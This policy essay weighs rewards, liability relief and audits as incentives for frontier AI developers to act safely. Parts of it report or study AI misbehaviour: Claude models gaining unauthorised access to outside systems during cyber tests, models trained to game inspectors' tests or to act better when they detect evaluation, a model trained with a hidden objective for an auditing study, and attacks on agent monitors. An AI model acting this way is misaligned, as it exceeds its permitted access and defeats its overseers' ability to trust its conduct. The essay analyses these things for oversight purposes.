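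Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do business with Anthropic. The formal designation followed on 3 March. On 4 March, the official whose memo had justified the designation emailed Anthropic's chief executive about a new contract, writing that "we are very close here".

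Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March, because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws:

| Date in 2026 | Court | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 26 March | Federal district court in California | The judge suspends the president's order, Hegseth's ban on contractors and one designation |
| 8 April | Federal appeals court in Washington, DC | The judges refuse to suspend the other designation |
| 27 August | California | The judge rules for Anthropic on most of its claims |
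| 25 September | Washington | The judges uphold the other designation by two votes to one |
| 13 October | Washington | Anthropic asks the full court to rehear the case |

The law in the California case covers the risk that an "adversary" might sabotage or maliciously alter a military system. Judge Rita Lin found no evidence that Anthropic would do this, and concluded that the government had punished the company for criticising it in public. She also found that the law gave Hegseth no power to make contractors cut all ties with Anthropic.

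The Washington case depended on a broader 2018 law, which covers "any person" who might manipulate a product so that it fails to work. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the majority thought good intentions made no difference. Anthropic couldn't alter a model the military was already using, but the military would need new versions, which Anthropic shaped through training. The majority also found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on regulation. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) quotes Judge Karen Henderson, who wrote in dissent that the law didn't cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

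*AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), a statement from a think tank close to the administration, argues that a supplier creates uncertainty for the military if it reserves control over lawful uses of a vital product. The Pentagon's concern about this is a good reason to buy from another supplier, which Lin agreed it was free to do, but a much weaker reason to stop contractors from using Claude in work unrelated to the military.

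The designation under the 2018 law remains in force, while the California ruling still blocks the wider bans. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse listed the Washington case as ongoing in mid-November (*Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse (2026) expects the full court to rehear it, because that court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

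The dispute shows how far the government's influence can extend beyond its own purchases. The Pentagon agreement was worth at most $100 million a year, but Anthropic feared that the full set of measures would reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". More than a hundred business customers had contacted the company with concerns about the measures before the California court stepped in. An ordinary purchasing preference wouldn't make other customers choose sides, so it would be a much smaller incentive than these measures.

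Anthropic kept its two limits even under this threat. The government also found it hard to do without the company, because it needs the best models and few companies make them. In April, senior White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on its new model, Mythos, and according to news reports, the National Security Agency and NASA were already deploying it.

The same buyer can reward caution one year and punish it the next, which is the most worrying lesson for a safety charter. OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal around the time Anthropic lost its place, so a rival gained from Anthropic's refusal. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that Anthropic, in its request for a rehearing, argued that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands. Developers will give less weight to a promised preference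 if they expect officials to change what they want. Congress could make the promise more credible by writing the criteria into law and letting developers appeal to a court.

### Computing power and places to build

Public computing programmes mostly serve universities. The US National AI Research Resource, which began as a pilot in January 2024, gives researchers and teachers time on government computers and on computers that companies have donated. Britain's Isambard-AI, a public supercomputer in Bristol, has 5,448 advanced chips. When it fully opened in July 2025, Elon Musk's xAI already had roughly 200,000 chips at one site in Memphis. All of Isambard-AI would have increased xAI's supply by less than 3%, so a share of it wouldn't persuade a frontier developer to change its behaviour.

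The same machine matters a great deal to an academic who can't afford to test large models. In 2025, the British government's AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project, which offers researchers grants of up to £1 million and access to computing power. The project funds safety research directly, so officials judge a research proposal instead of a whole company. Public computing power could also be valuable to a small company, but making powerful models cheaper to train might bring more developers into the race.

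Frontier developers are more likely to be short of electricity and sites where they can build quickly. President Biden tried to use this shortage on 14 January 2025, when he ordered the Departments of Defense and Energy to each find at least three sites that companies could lease for very large AI data centres. The companies would have had to supply enough clean power, meet security standards, and help evaluate the national-security risks of models developed there.

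President Trump revoked the order on 23 July 2025, before it had produced any leases, so nobody knows whether companies would have accepted Biden's safety conditions or built on private land instead. Trump's replacement order still offered federal land and faster permits, but dropped the condition on evaluating models. The Department of Energy named four sites on 24 July.

The reward could have been large. If a new data centre would earn $5 billion a year after running costs, opening it six months earlier would be worth $2.5 billion, or 250 times the $10 million tax credit. But federal land has that value only if building there is faster, and many American states also compete to attract data centres. A developer could also train its most dangerous model somewhere else, unless the conditions covered all of its models.

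This reward also speeds up development, which a government worried about safety may want to avoid. Cheaper computing power can raise the risk of disaster, and Jensen and colleagues found that subsidising a slightly more careful developer often does harm. Making the same offer to every developer that meets a demanding standard would therefore be safer than picking a favourite. The standard would also have to apply throughout the lease. Once a company has spent billions on a building, losing the site would be a severe penalty, but after Anthropic's experience a company might hesitate to give a government that much power over it.

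### Prizes and recognition

Prizes can reward a result without specifying how to achieve it. The US defence research agency DARPA did this with its AI Cyber Challenge, in which teams built systems to find and repair security flaws in software. In the August 2025 final, the organisers planted flaws in real programs, and the teams' systems found 54 of them and repaired 43. The winning team received $4 million. The organisers could award the prize fairly because they knew where the planted flaws were, but nobody knows where all the flaws in a frontier model are.

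Arbel would rely more on prestige. A presidential medal would honour perhaps three organisations a year for breakthroughs in AI safety, if they published some of their methods, and a public leaderboard would show who solved recognised safety problems first. His model is the Baldrige Award, an American prize for quality in business that carries no money. A study for the government estimated its benefits at about 820 times its costs. That figure is doubtful, because companies that apply may have been about to improve anyway. Workplace safety programmes that offered recognition had the same problem.

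He also argues that companies can't reliably fake prestige. This argument is more convincing for a medal that experts award than for a leaderboard, because developers can train a model to do well on a known test. There are only a handful of frontier developers, so a medal for three organisations a year would soon stop being scarce unless most winners were universities or small research groups.

Arbel also proposes rewarding developers for sharing their discoveries. A developer that publishes a better safety method can't normally stop rivals from using it, so it has less reason to pay for the research. Arbel would let the developer patent the method and charge modest royalties, but require it to license the method to everyone on fair terms. But safety methods already spread for free when companies publish them, and a royalty could slow this down. A patent owner would also struggle to find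 out whether a rival had secretly used its method in training.

### Are rewards worth trying?

Arbel thinks rewards suit a political climate in which Congress resists regulation, because no senator has to defend restrictions on American companies. This argument was stronger when he made it in April 2026 than it is now. By September, senators from both parties were discussing a power to block unsafe models, and several states had passed laws with fines. The tax credit had already failed to get into a budget law written by the party it was supposed to appeal to. Arbel doesn't treat rewards as a complete policy. The AI Frontiers profile *Yonathan Arbel* lists another article in which he supports giving the government the right to pause AI.

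Arbel argues more convincingly that nobody yet knows enough to write good rules. Subsidised research could find out which precautions work, and courts could later expect any reasonable developer to take them. His example is the three-point seat belt, which Volvo introduced in 1959 and let other carmakers copy, nine years before American law required seat belts in new cars. But only about one American in seven wore a seat belt in the early 1980s, before states began to require it. The example supports funding the invention and then requiring people to use it more than it supports relying on rewards alone.

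The most obvious objection is that the sums are too small. At its third-quarter rate in 2026, Anthropic earned $10 million in about 80 minutes. Arbel replies that a credit only has to influence where the next team of engineers goes, which is plausible for research a company is already inclined to do. But a research credit doesn't help with the most expensive precautions, such as delaying a model. A developer that waits six weeks could lose far more than $10 million, and the credit would pay nothing for the delay.

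The small sums at least answer the complaint about giving public money to rich companies. If five developers each raised their safety spending by $40 million, a 25% credit on the increase would cost the government $50 million. That complaint is much more serious for the customer credit, which could cost billions.

Critics also worry that companies will relabel work on capability as work on safety. Arbel replies that an elaborate scheme to divert a modest subsidy would be irrational, since companies already have all the incentive they need to invest in capability and could damage their reputation. But a company could relabel work without any scheme. It might spend $40 million on making its model follow instructions more reliably, which customers want anyway, and its tax department could honestly describe this as alignment research. Drug companies claimed the orphan drug credit for products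 that were far from neglected. Narotzki reports that the earlier draft addressed the measurement problem by proposing to start with broad categories of spending that officials can verify and refine them later, because waiting for perfect measures would favour capability research. That may justify introducing a small credit now, but the rough categories are a reason to keep it small until they improve.

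A safety subsidy can intensify the race between developers. In the earlier example with two developers, it lowered the risk of disaster but also led them to buy more computing power to improve performance. Arbel's claim that rewards have little downside therefore seems too strong. The danger is probably smallest when the subsidy funds research that developers must publish, because every competitor can use it.

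## Liability relief in exchange for safety commitments

A government can protect a developer from lawsuits without spending public money, because victims bear the cost instead. How much the developer gains depends on how likely it would be to lose a lawsuit without that protection.

### When victims can sue a developer

A victim usually has to prove negligence, meaning that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the harm. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil argues that courts interpret reasonable care narrowly. After a car accident, a court asks whether the driver was speeding or texting, but not whether the trip was worth the risk. Likewise, a developer that ran all the standard tests probably won't be liable if somebody gets around its safeguards and uses its model for a huge scam, even if its engineers knew the safeguards were weak.

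Victims can also argue that an AI system is a defective product. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* reports that a court let such a claim proceed against the developer of the chatbot Character.AI. According to Schneier's *AI and Liability* (2026), a German court held Google liable for its AI search summaries in June 2026. The court rejected Google's defence that users could check the answers themselves.

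The law is less clear about AI agents, which act on their own. *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out that the main US hacking law requires proof of intent, which is hard to provide if no human told the agent to break in. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) adds that few precedents show whether the developer or the business using the agent should pay. The Trump administration still prefers lawsuits to new rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that the best way to guarantee safety is to make creators "liable for what they build and generate".

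### Four kinds of relief

Suppose a developer has a 1% chance of having to pay a $10 billion judgment. This costs it $100 million on average, so full immunity is worth up to $100 million, or ten times the $10 million research credit in the earlier example. Weaker forms of relief are worth less:

| Relief | What it changes | Average cost of judgments | Value to the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | $100 million | – |
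| Immunity | Victims can't sue | 0 | $100 million |
| Cap of $1 billion | Victims can win, but collect at most $1 billion | $10 million | $90 million |
| Defence for following a standard | The developer wins if it proves that it followed the standard (assumed to work nine times in ten) | $10 million | $90 million |
| Presumption of reasonable care | The court assumes that the developer was careful unless the victim proves otherwise (assumed to defeat one successful claim in five) | $80 million | $20 million |

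A presumption that the developer took reasonable care gives the least protection, because victims in an ordinary negligence case already have to prove carelessness. The nuclear industry has a liability cap, and the SAFETY Act combines a cap with a possible defence.

Liability relief is worth the most to the most dangerous developers. Immunity from a $10 billion judgment is worth $300 million to a developer with a 3% chance of facing it, but only $10 million to one with a 0.1% chance. If the safety certificate required for immunity costs $50 million, only the more dangerous developer will want it. A government therefore can't assume that the companies that apply are the safest, and it has to set a standard strict enough that a dangerous developer can't pass without changing its practices.

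### Meeting the standard and stopping there

Relief can persuade a developer to meet a standard but discourage it from doing anything more. Suppose a disaster would cost victims $30 billion, of which the developer could pay only $10 billion, and the chance of the disaster is 1%. An official standard requires procedures that cost $40 million and lower that chance by 0.3 percentage points. The developer also knows of an extra precaution, not in the standard, that costs $20 million and lowers the chance by 0.4 points. It chooses whatever minimises its total cost, including the damages it expects to pay:

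| Rule | What the developer does | Chance of disaster | Developer's total cost | Victims' average uncompensated loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary liability | Takes only the extra precaution | 0.6% | $80 million | $120 million |
| Immunity for meeting the standard | Meets only the standard | 0.7% | $40 million | $210 million |
| Cap of $6 billion for meeting the standard | Does both | 0.3% | $78 million | $72 million |

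With immunity, the developer meets a standard it would otherwise have ignored, but it drops the cheaper and more effective precaution because a disaster would no longer cost it anything. The cap works better because the developer still has something to lose, but it has to be between $5 billion and about $6.7 billion. The developer would drop the extra precaution if the cap were lower and ignore the standard if it were higher. A government that doesn't know the developer's costs could easily miss that range.

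Immunity would also reduce the risk if the standard already included every useful precaution, but that is unlikely for frontier AI. Weil quotes a letter in which Anthropic told California lawmakers that best practices in AI safety are still "the subject of original scientific research". A standard written today could soon leave out the most important precautions.

### Proposals for relief

| Proposal | Condition | Protection | Status in December 2026 |
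|---|---|---|---|
| Dean Ball's private governance plan (2025) | Certification by a private body that the government licenses | No liability when other people misuse the developer's models | A proposal only |
| California's SB 813 | Certification by an approved private body | Immunity or a legal defence in the 2025 versions | Law since September, in a much-changed form |
| Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act (2025) | Publishing technical documents about the model | Immunity for errors when professionals use the model for clients | Not passed |
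| Texas's AI law | Finding a violation through testing or an internal review that follows a recognised risk framework | A defence against state fines | In force since January |

Ball, a policy analyst who later worked in the Trump White House, wanted private certifiers to compete for developers' business and update their standards faster than a legislature could. A reader of Ball's newsletter, Hyperdimensional, asked in a comment why they wouldn't compete by offering the loosest rules. Ball's plan would let the government revoke a negligent certifier's licence, and the developers it had certified would lose their liability protection. This would give developers a reason to avoid lax certifiers, but only if they expected the government to notice the negligence.

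SB 813 began as a similar scheme. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's official analysis, *SB 813* (2025), describes the protection as civil immunity for harm caused by a certified model, while the law firm Pillsbury describes it as an affirmative defence, which a developer would have to raise and prove in court. The attorney general would have appointed the certifiers for three-year terms, according to the Reason Foundation's *California's Senate Bill 813 is a novel approach to AI safety*.

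Lawmakers then rewrote the bill several times before the governor signed it on 9 September 2026. Telecompaper's *Californian law-makers back voluntary AI safety framework with third-party checks* calls the final version voluntary, and StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) describes a system for outside bodies to assess AI models. Both emphasise checking rather than immunity, so the original protection may not have survived. Even without it, a developer could show a jury its certificate as evidence of reasonable care.

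California plans to certify the verifiers by 2028, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026). These verifiers may find it hard to stay independent because testing frontier models is expensive. When the evaluation group METR investigated a hack of the AI platform Hugging Face, it used $400,000 worth of AI services, which OpenAI paid for.

The RISE Act covers AI used by professionals such as doctors and lawyers. NBC News reported that it wouldn't protect developers that act recklessly or commit wilful misconduct. A patient could still sue the doctor, so the bill would leave fewer victims without compensation than full immunity would. It might also make doctors check the model's advice more carefully, much as aircraft owners became more careful when they could no longer sue manufacturers. But a doctor can't repair the model, and the bill rewards disclosure instead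 of safety, so a developer that honestly described a mediocre model could qualify for protection.

Texas is one of several states that protect companies for following recognised frameworks. MultiState's *Who Pays When AI Causes Harm?* mentions safe harbours based on the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's AI risk framework. The Texas law mainly bans certain intentional abuses, such as designing AI to encourage suicide, and presumes that companies used reasonable care. Only the state can sue under it, for up to $200,000 per violation, so its safe harbour doesn't stop victims from bringing ordinary negligence claims. This makes the safe harbour worth far less to a frontier developer than protection from a $10 billion judgment.

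### The case for stronger liability

Weil wants courts to apply strict liability to frontier AI, as they do to blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger. A developer would then pay for the harm its systems cause even if it had taken reasonable care. The developer knows its own systems best, so Weil would let it decide which precautions are worthwhile, as long as it pays when they fail. This avoids the main problem with relief, because a developer always gains from reducing the risk further. The Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group with a model bill on strict liability, adds that victims can't prove negligence when they can't get the evidence held inside a developer's laboratory.

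Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the CLAIM Act on 7 October 2026. Targeted News Service gives its full name as the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct Act. Stanciuc reports that the bill would make developers responsible for harm even if they took reasonable care. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy prefer a narrower rule for hacking by AI agents. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) describes Hawley's plan to hold developers liable for reckless design and users for reckless deployment.

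The race model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* gives another reason for private liability. Suppose deploying AGI costs $100 billion and has a 10% chance of causing a disaster that costs each of two rivals $2 trillion. Holding back doesn't protect a rival from the disaster, so each wants to go first once the prize is worth more than

$100 billion / 0.9 = $111 billion,

however bad the disaster would be. Counting both rivals' losses, deployment is worthwhile only if the prize exceeds

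($100 billion + 0.1 × $4 trillion) / 0.9 = $556 billion.

Liability that falls only on the developer that deploys can close this gap. In the model, the liability has to be twice one developer's loss, or $4 trillion, which no company could pay. A smaller liability of $500 billion would still help by raising the first threshold from $111 billion to $167 billion.

That calculation assumes the developer pays only if the disaster happens. But the same paper recommends a deposit that a developer would lose for deploying AGI without a safety certificate, even if nothing went wrong. If the developer is certain to lose the deposit, $400 billion is enough to close the gap in this example. Such a deposit works more like a fine for skipping certification than like liability for harm. The paper also warns that a developer might give up the deposit anyway if losing the race meant losing everything.

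### Limits of lawsuits

Strict liability removes the dispute over whether the developer was careful, but the victim still has to prove what caused the harm. Weil concedes that lawsuits work badly when the chain of causes is long. If a developer publishes research that helps its rivals catch up and one of them rushes out a dangerous model, the victims can't realistically sue the first developer. Nobody could sue over AI interference in an election either.

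Companies also can't pay for the worst disasters. Weil proposes charging them extra, as punitive damages, after a near miss, an accident that could easily have been catastrophic. Suppose a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion. If there are 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, a court could charge $10 billion for each one, which a large developer could pay. If there are only ten, it would have to charge $1 trillion for each. Weil accepts that punitive damages won't work if near misses are that rare, and suggests requiring approval before release as a backstop. Courts would also have to estimate how bad each near miss could have been.

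Lawsuits are also slow. LawAI, a legal research group, told the US Senate that courts may respond slowly because they can only consider the cases brought before them. If a company discounts future costs by 10% a year, a 1% chance of paying $10 billion in ten years is an expected cost of only about $39 million today.

These weaknesses also make relief less valuable, because a developer won't do much to escape a lawsuit it doesn't fear. Stronger liability would make relief more valuable. If strict liability raised the chance of the $10 billion judgment from 1% to 3%, a safe harbour could be worth up to $300 million. The two approaches can therefore work together, with strict liability for most developers and capped liability for those that meet a demanding standard.

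### Federal duties in return for overriding state laws

Congress has been considering a related bargain, in which it would replace state AI laws with federal safety duties, giving companies one set of rules to follow. An attempt to override state laws without adding federal duties has already failed, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI regulation that the House had put in its 2025 budget bill.

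In June 2026 Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, released a draft bill, the Great American AI Act. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* reports that the bill would stop states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years. In return, large developers would have to publish and follow plans for catastrophic risks, report incidents and accept outside audits, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026). Companies that broke the rules could face fines and court orders.

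Supporters argue that AI risks cross state lines, so people's protection shouldn't depend on where they live. Public Citizen's *Obernolte-Trahan Bill Strips States Authority to Protect Consumers, Workers, and Children* (2026) objects that the draft would leave oversight to a federal government that has repeatedly failed to pass meaningful protections.

An override is a weak incentive for any single developer, because even developers that break the federal rules benefit from it. It may win the industry's support for a law, but compliance would then depend on fines and court orders. The three-year limit helps a little, since Congress could let the override lapse if companies behaved badly. The override might also prevent a state from imposing strict liability specifically on AI developers, though ordinary negligence law would probably survive because it doesn't target AI.

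The Senate has discussed a stronger version. Stan reported in September that John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill that would both block unsafe models and override state AI laws. A separate draft from March, the Trump America AI Act, would create a duty of care for developers but let states offer greater protection, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026).

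Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports that the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee published another plan for catastrophic risks on 7 October, the day Trahan released the CLAIM Act. Congress had passed none of these proposals by early December. Any bill still pending when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will expire, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

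## Whether safe developers can be told from unsafe ones

A government can't pay careful developers or fine careless ones unless it can tell which is which. The compliance condition used so far, that the reward and penalty together must cover the cost of compliance, assumes the government can always tell.

### The compliance condition with mistakes

Let *x* be the chance of a false alarm (failing a compliant developer) and *y* the chance of a miss (passing a non-compliant one). With a reward *R*, a penalty *P* and a compliance cost *k*, a developer that complies earns on average

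(1 − *x*)*R* − *xP* − *k*,

and one that doesn't comply earns

*yR* − (1 − *y*)*P*.

Complying is worthwhile when the first amount is at least as large as the second. Collecting the terms in *R* and *P* gives

(1 − *x* − *y*) × (*R* + *P*) ≥ *k*.

Suppose compliance costs $60 million, *x* is 0.1 and *y* is 0.3. The bracket is then 0.6, so the reward and penalty must total at least $100 million. The total rises steeply as inspectors get worse:

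| *x* + *y* | Reward plus penalty needed if compliance costs $60 million |
|---|---|
| 0 | $60 million |
| 0.2 | $75 million |
| 0.4 | $100 million |
| 0.6 | $150 million |
| 0.8 | $300 million |
| 1 | No amount is enough |

In the last row, careful and careless developers are equally likely to pass, so a developer gains nothing by being careful.

As in the earlier token example, the two errors cause different harms. With a $100 million penalty, one careful developer in ten pays the fine on top of the $60 million it has already spent. With a $100 million reward, three careless developers in ten collect the money. They also gain an official endorsement, which may lead customers and investors to trust them more than they should. A government therefore has a reason to prefer rewards if its inspectors often flag careful developers, and penalties if they often pass careless ones.

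The condition assumes that developers don't try to fool the inspector. Suppose a careless developer can spend $20 million coaching its model for the inspector's tests, which raises its chance of passing from 0.3 to 0.6. When the incentives total $100 million, coaching brings in $30 million on average, so it is more profitable than either complying or doing nothing. The government has to raise the total to about $133 million to make compliance the better choice. If coaching let the careless developer pass as often as a careful one, no incentive would be large enough. An AI model may also detect that it is being tested and behave better than in ordinary use.

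### What a government could judge

| Basis for the reward or penalty | How easy it is to verify | How close it is to safety | How an unsafe developer could still pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending | The total is easy, its purpose is not | Distant | Relabel other research as safety research |
| Procedures | Easiest | Fairly distant | Follow every step and ignore the findings |
| Test results | Hard, because the inspector needs expertise and access | Closer | Train the model for the test |
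| Harm done | Easy after a visible accident, hard otherwise | Closest | Be lucky, or avoid looking |

Procedures are the easiest to verify because they leave records. An official can find out whether a developer ran a particular test, or waited for an outside review before a release, without deciding whether the model is safe. Harm is the most direct measure of safety, since precautions exist to prevent it, but a government that waits for harm may learn very little about the risk of rare disasters. Suppose a careful developer has a 1% chance of causing a disaster each year and a careless one has a 3% chance. After ten years, 90% of careful developers and 74% of careless ones would still have caused no disaster. Judging developers by whether they have caused one gives a false-alarm rate of about 0.10 and a miss rate of 0.74, so the incentives would have to total about $360 million to make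 a $60 million precaution worthwhile for a developer.

Smaller incidents are more common, but even the developer may not notice them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The models were taking cybersecurity tests that a configuration error had connected to the open internet. The company found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 records of model activity. In August 2026, while preparing material for the evaluation group METR, it discovered a set of records it had overlooked, which contained a fourth case from January. It then searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. If developers were fined for each incident, they would have a good reason not to run searches like the last one.

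### Safety tests that measure capability

Test results are a less sensible compromise than they seem, because many safety tests mostly measure how capable a model is. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) gave each of 26 chat models a capability score, based on tests of subjects such as mathematics, reasoning and medicine. The score combined the results in the way that best captured the differences between the models. They then checked whether models with higher capability scores also ranked higher on safety tests. A correlation of 100% would mean the two rankings were identical.

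For MT-Bench, which uses AI models to grade answers in conversations, the correlation was 78.7%. For Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers, it was 62.1%. By comparison, the capability tests correlated with each other at 67.5% on average. MT-Bench rankings also correlated at 79.8% with the computing power used in training, so a government that paid for high MT-Bench scores would largely be paying developers to train bigger models.

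These two tests measure whether an answer is pleasing or useful more than whether a model is dangerous, though people often describe them as measures of alignment, meaning how well a model does what people want. The result is therefore a reason to be wary of such labels, but it doesn't show that safety is impossible to test. Ren and colleagues point out that a low correlation with capability doesn't make a test good, but they recommend that every new safety test report that correlation. A government could go further and compare each model with others of similar capability. If such models usually score 80 on a safety test, a developer whose model scores 84 may have done something extra, while one whose model scores 80 may have done nothing.

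The models in the study are more than two years old, so the exact percentages are out of date. Recent assessments make the problem look worse in one respect, because evaluators now often treat a lack of capability as the main evidence of safety. A more capable model can therefore look safer on a test like MT-Bench but more dangerous to an evaluator.

### METR's verdict on Anthropic

Anthropic argued in its August 2026 risk report that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, meaning the pursuit of goals their developer didn't intend. In METR's October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low as of July, but attributed this mostly to the models' limited capabilities, not to Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far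 from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

In May, METR had reached a similar split verdict on whether Anthropic's models could cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) agreed the risk was very low, but only because of evidence that had appeared since Anthropic wrote its report. On the report's evidence alone, it would probably have disagreed. It also found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again judged the risk low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

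On these findings, Anthropic could earn a reward or a penalty, depending on how the government words its standard. If the standard requires only that the risk be low, Anthropic passes all three reviews. If it requires the developer to prove that the risk is low, Anthropic fails at least the reviews from May and October. Requiring proof will produce fewer misses but more false alarms. That seems better for catastrophic risks, but if nobody yet knows how to prove that a model is safe, every frontier developer might fail, and the standard wouldn't distinguish careful developers from careless ones.

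### "Not a safe AI company"

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic first sold shares to the public, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety published a harsher verdict. *The MisAnthropic Statement* accuses the company of weakening its safety pledges, lobbying for self-serving rules, and racing to build AI that improves itself despite its own warnings about the danger. It concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". More than 1,000 people had signed it by 24 November, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*.

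The statement and METR's reviews don't necessarily conflict, because METR was judging the danger from existing models, while the signatories were judging the company's plans and conduct. A developer can have fairly harmless models now and reckless plans for next year's models. The signatures are weak evidence of how dangerous any particular model is, since many of the signatories are mathematicians, philosophers and lawyers with no inside access to Anthropic.

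The statement is more useful as evidence of how hard it would be to agree on a standard. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘Not a safe AI company’* that the signatories include AI safety researchers and accelerationists, who want AI built as fast as possible. Max Tegmark, whose Future of Life Institute campaigns against AI risks, signed it, and so did Guillaume Verdon, who founded an accelerationist movement. They agreed to condemn one company but would presumably write very different rules for the industry.

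The signatories also didn't claim that Anthropic's rivals were safer. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, argues that a company can be the best available and still not be good enough. A prize for the safest developer could therefore go to a company that fails any reasonable minimum standard, and that company could advertise the award. The signatories accuse Anthropic of already using its reputation for safety to attract investors. Hiscott and Hendrycks estimate that it raised more than $81 billion from the share sale. Nobody knows how much of that depended on its reputation, but even 1% would be far more than the tax credits that governments have considered. If Anthropic doesn't deserve its reputation, investors have mistaken an unsafe developer for a safe one, and if it does, the signatories have made the opposite mistake.

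### What outside auditors have seen

Outside auditors have so far depended on developers for access, and often for permission to publish. METR's work with Anthropic in autumn 2026 shows how quickly the terms can change:

| METR's work | What it relied on | Anthropic's control over the text |
|---|---|---|
| September, evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1 | Mainly information from Anthropic, plus a few tests over ten working days | Could review and edit it |
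| October, misalignment review | Only Anthropic's internal risk report | Could veto or redact it, but made no redactions |
| November, assessment of how much AI speeds up research | Extensive private data | Could redact private information, but METR could disclose that it had |

For the September evaluation, METR (2026) received the model's scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. A dishonest developer could have misled it fairly easily. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team would get access like an employee's. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic can no longer veto what they publish.

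Despite better access, most of the evidence that METR found most informative isn't public. Anthropic redacted it in November to avoid helping other developers move faster. Readers of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) therefore have to trust its conclusions without seeing much of the basis for them. Even METR and Anthropic's own researchers were uncertain how to interpret the evidence.

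Auditors have been more successful at finding specific faults. METR's *Updates* describes two exercises in which outsiders spent three weeks attacking the systems that developers use to monitor their own AI agents, first at Anthropic and later at OpenAI. The outsiders found new vulnerabilities both times, but auditors can't tell how many they have missed.

To measure how often auditors miss problems, somebody has to plant one and see whether they find it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to investigate it. Three teams could examine the model's internal workings and training data, and they found the goal. The fourth could only talk to the model, and failed. Four teams are too few to estimate an error rate, and the experiment had no harmless model for comparison, so it couldn't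 measure false alarms. A government could repeat it with more teams and a mixture of sound and flawed models before relying on auditors to award large sums.

### Who pays the auditors

An auditor that depends on a developer for money or access has a reason to be lenient. METR is funded by donations, and it reported in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. But it accepts free use of AI models from the companies it assesses.

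In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), the blogger SE Gyges says he or she thinks METR isn't independent. The most serious objection is that METR is too close to the people it assesses, and METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. METR also has only about 35 employees to Anthropic's thousands, and it accepts free access to models that is worth a lot of money. SE Gyges traces some of its funding, through another organisation, to investors in Anthropic, though that doesn't prove they influenced its work. SE Gyges gives the least weight to the objection that Anthropic can withdraw METR's access whenever it likes. METR's criticisms in October and November suggest that it isn't simply doing the company a favour, but nobody can know what it would have written if its access hadn't been at risk. A law that required developers to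 admit auditors would remove that pressure.

Auditors also need a reason to work hard. In *Both eyes open*, the paper mentioned earlier that compares bounties for regulators with payments in advance, Bova, Di Stefano and Han assume that developers learn how thorough their private regulator is and behave accordingly. Suppose thorough checks cost a regulator $1 million more than cheap ones, and cheap checks catch only 30% of unsafe developers. Developers behave safely under a thorough regulator and unsafely under a lax one. If the bounty or the advance payment is $5 million, the regulators earn:

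| Payment | Thorough regulator's average earnings per developer | Lax regulator's average earnings per developer |
|---|---|---|
| Bounty for catching an unsafe developer | −$1 million | $1.5 million |
| Payment in advance, lost after a miss | $4 million | $1.5 million |

Only the advance payment, which Bova and colleagues recommend, makes it worthwhile for the regulator to be thorough. However, the table assumes that every miss is eventually discovered. In this example, being thorough pays better only if at least 29% of misses are. If the regulator missed a flaw that could cause a catastrophe, the government might not find out until the catastrophe happened, so it would need a second team to recheck some of the regulator's work.

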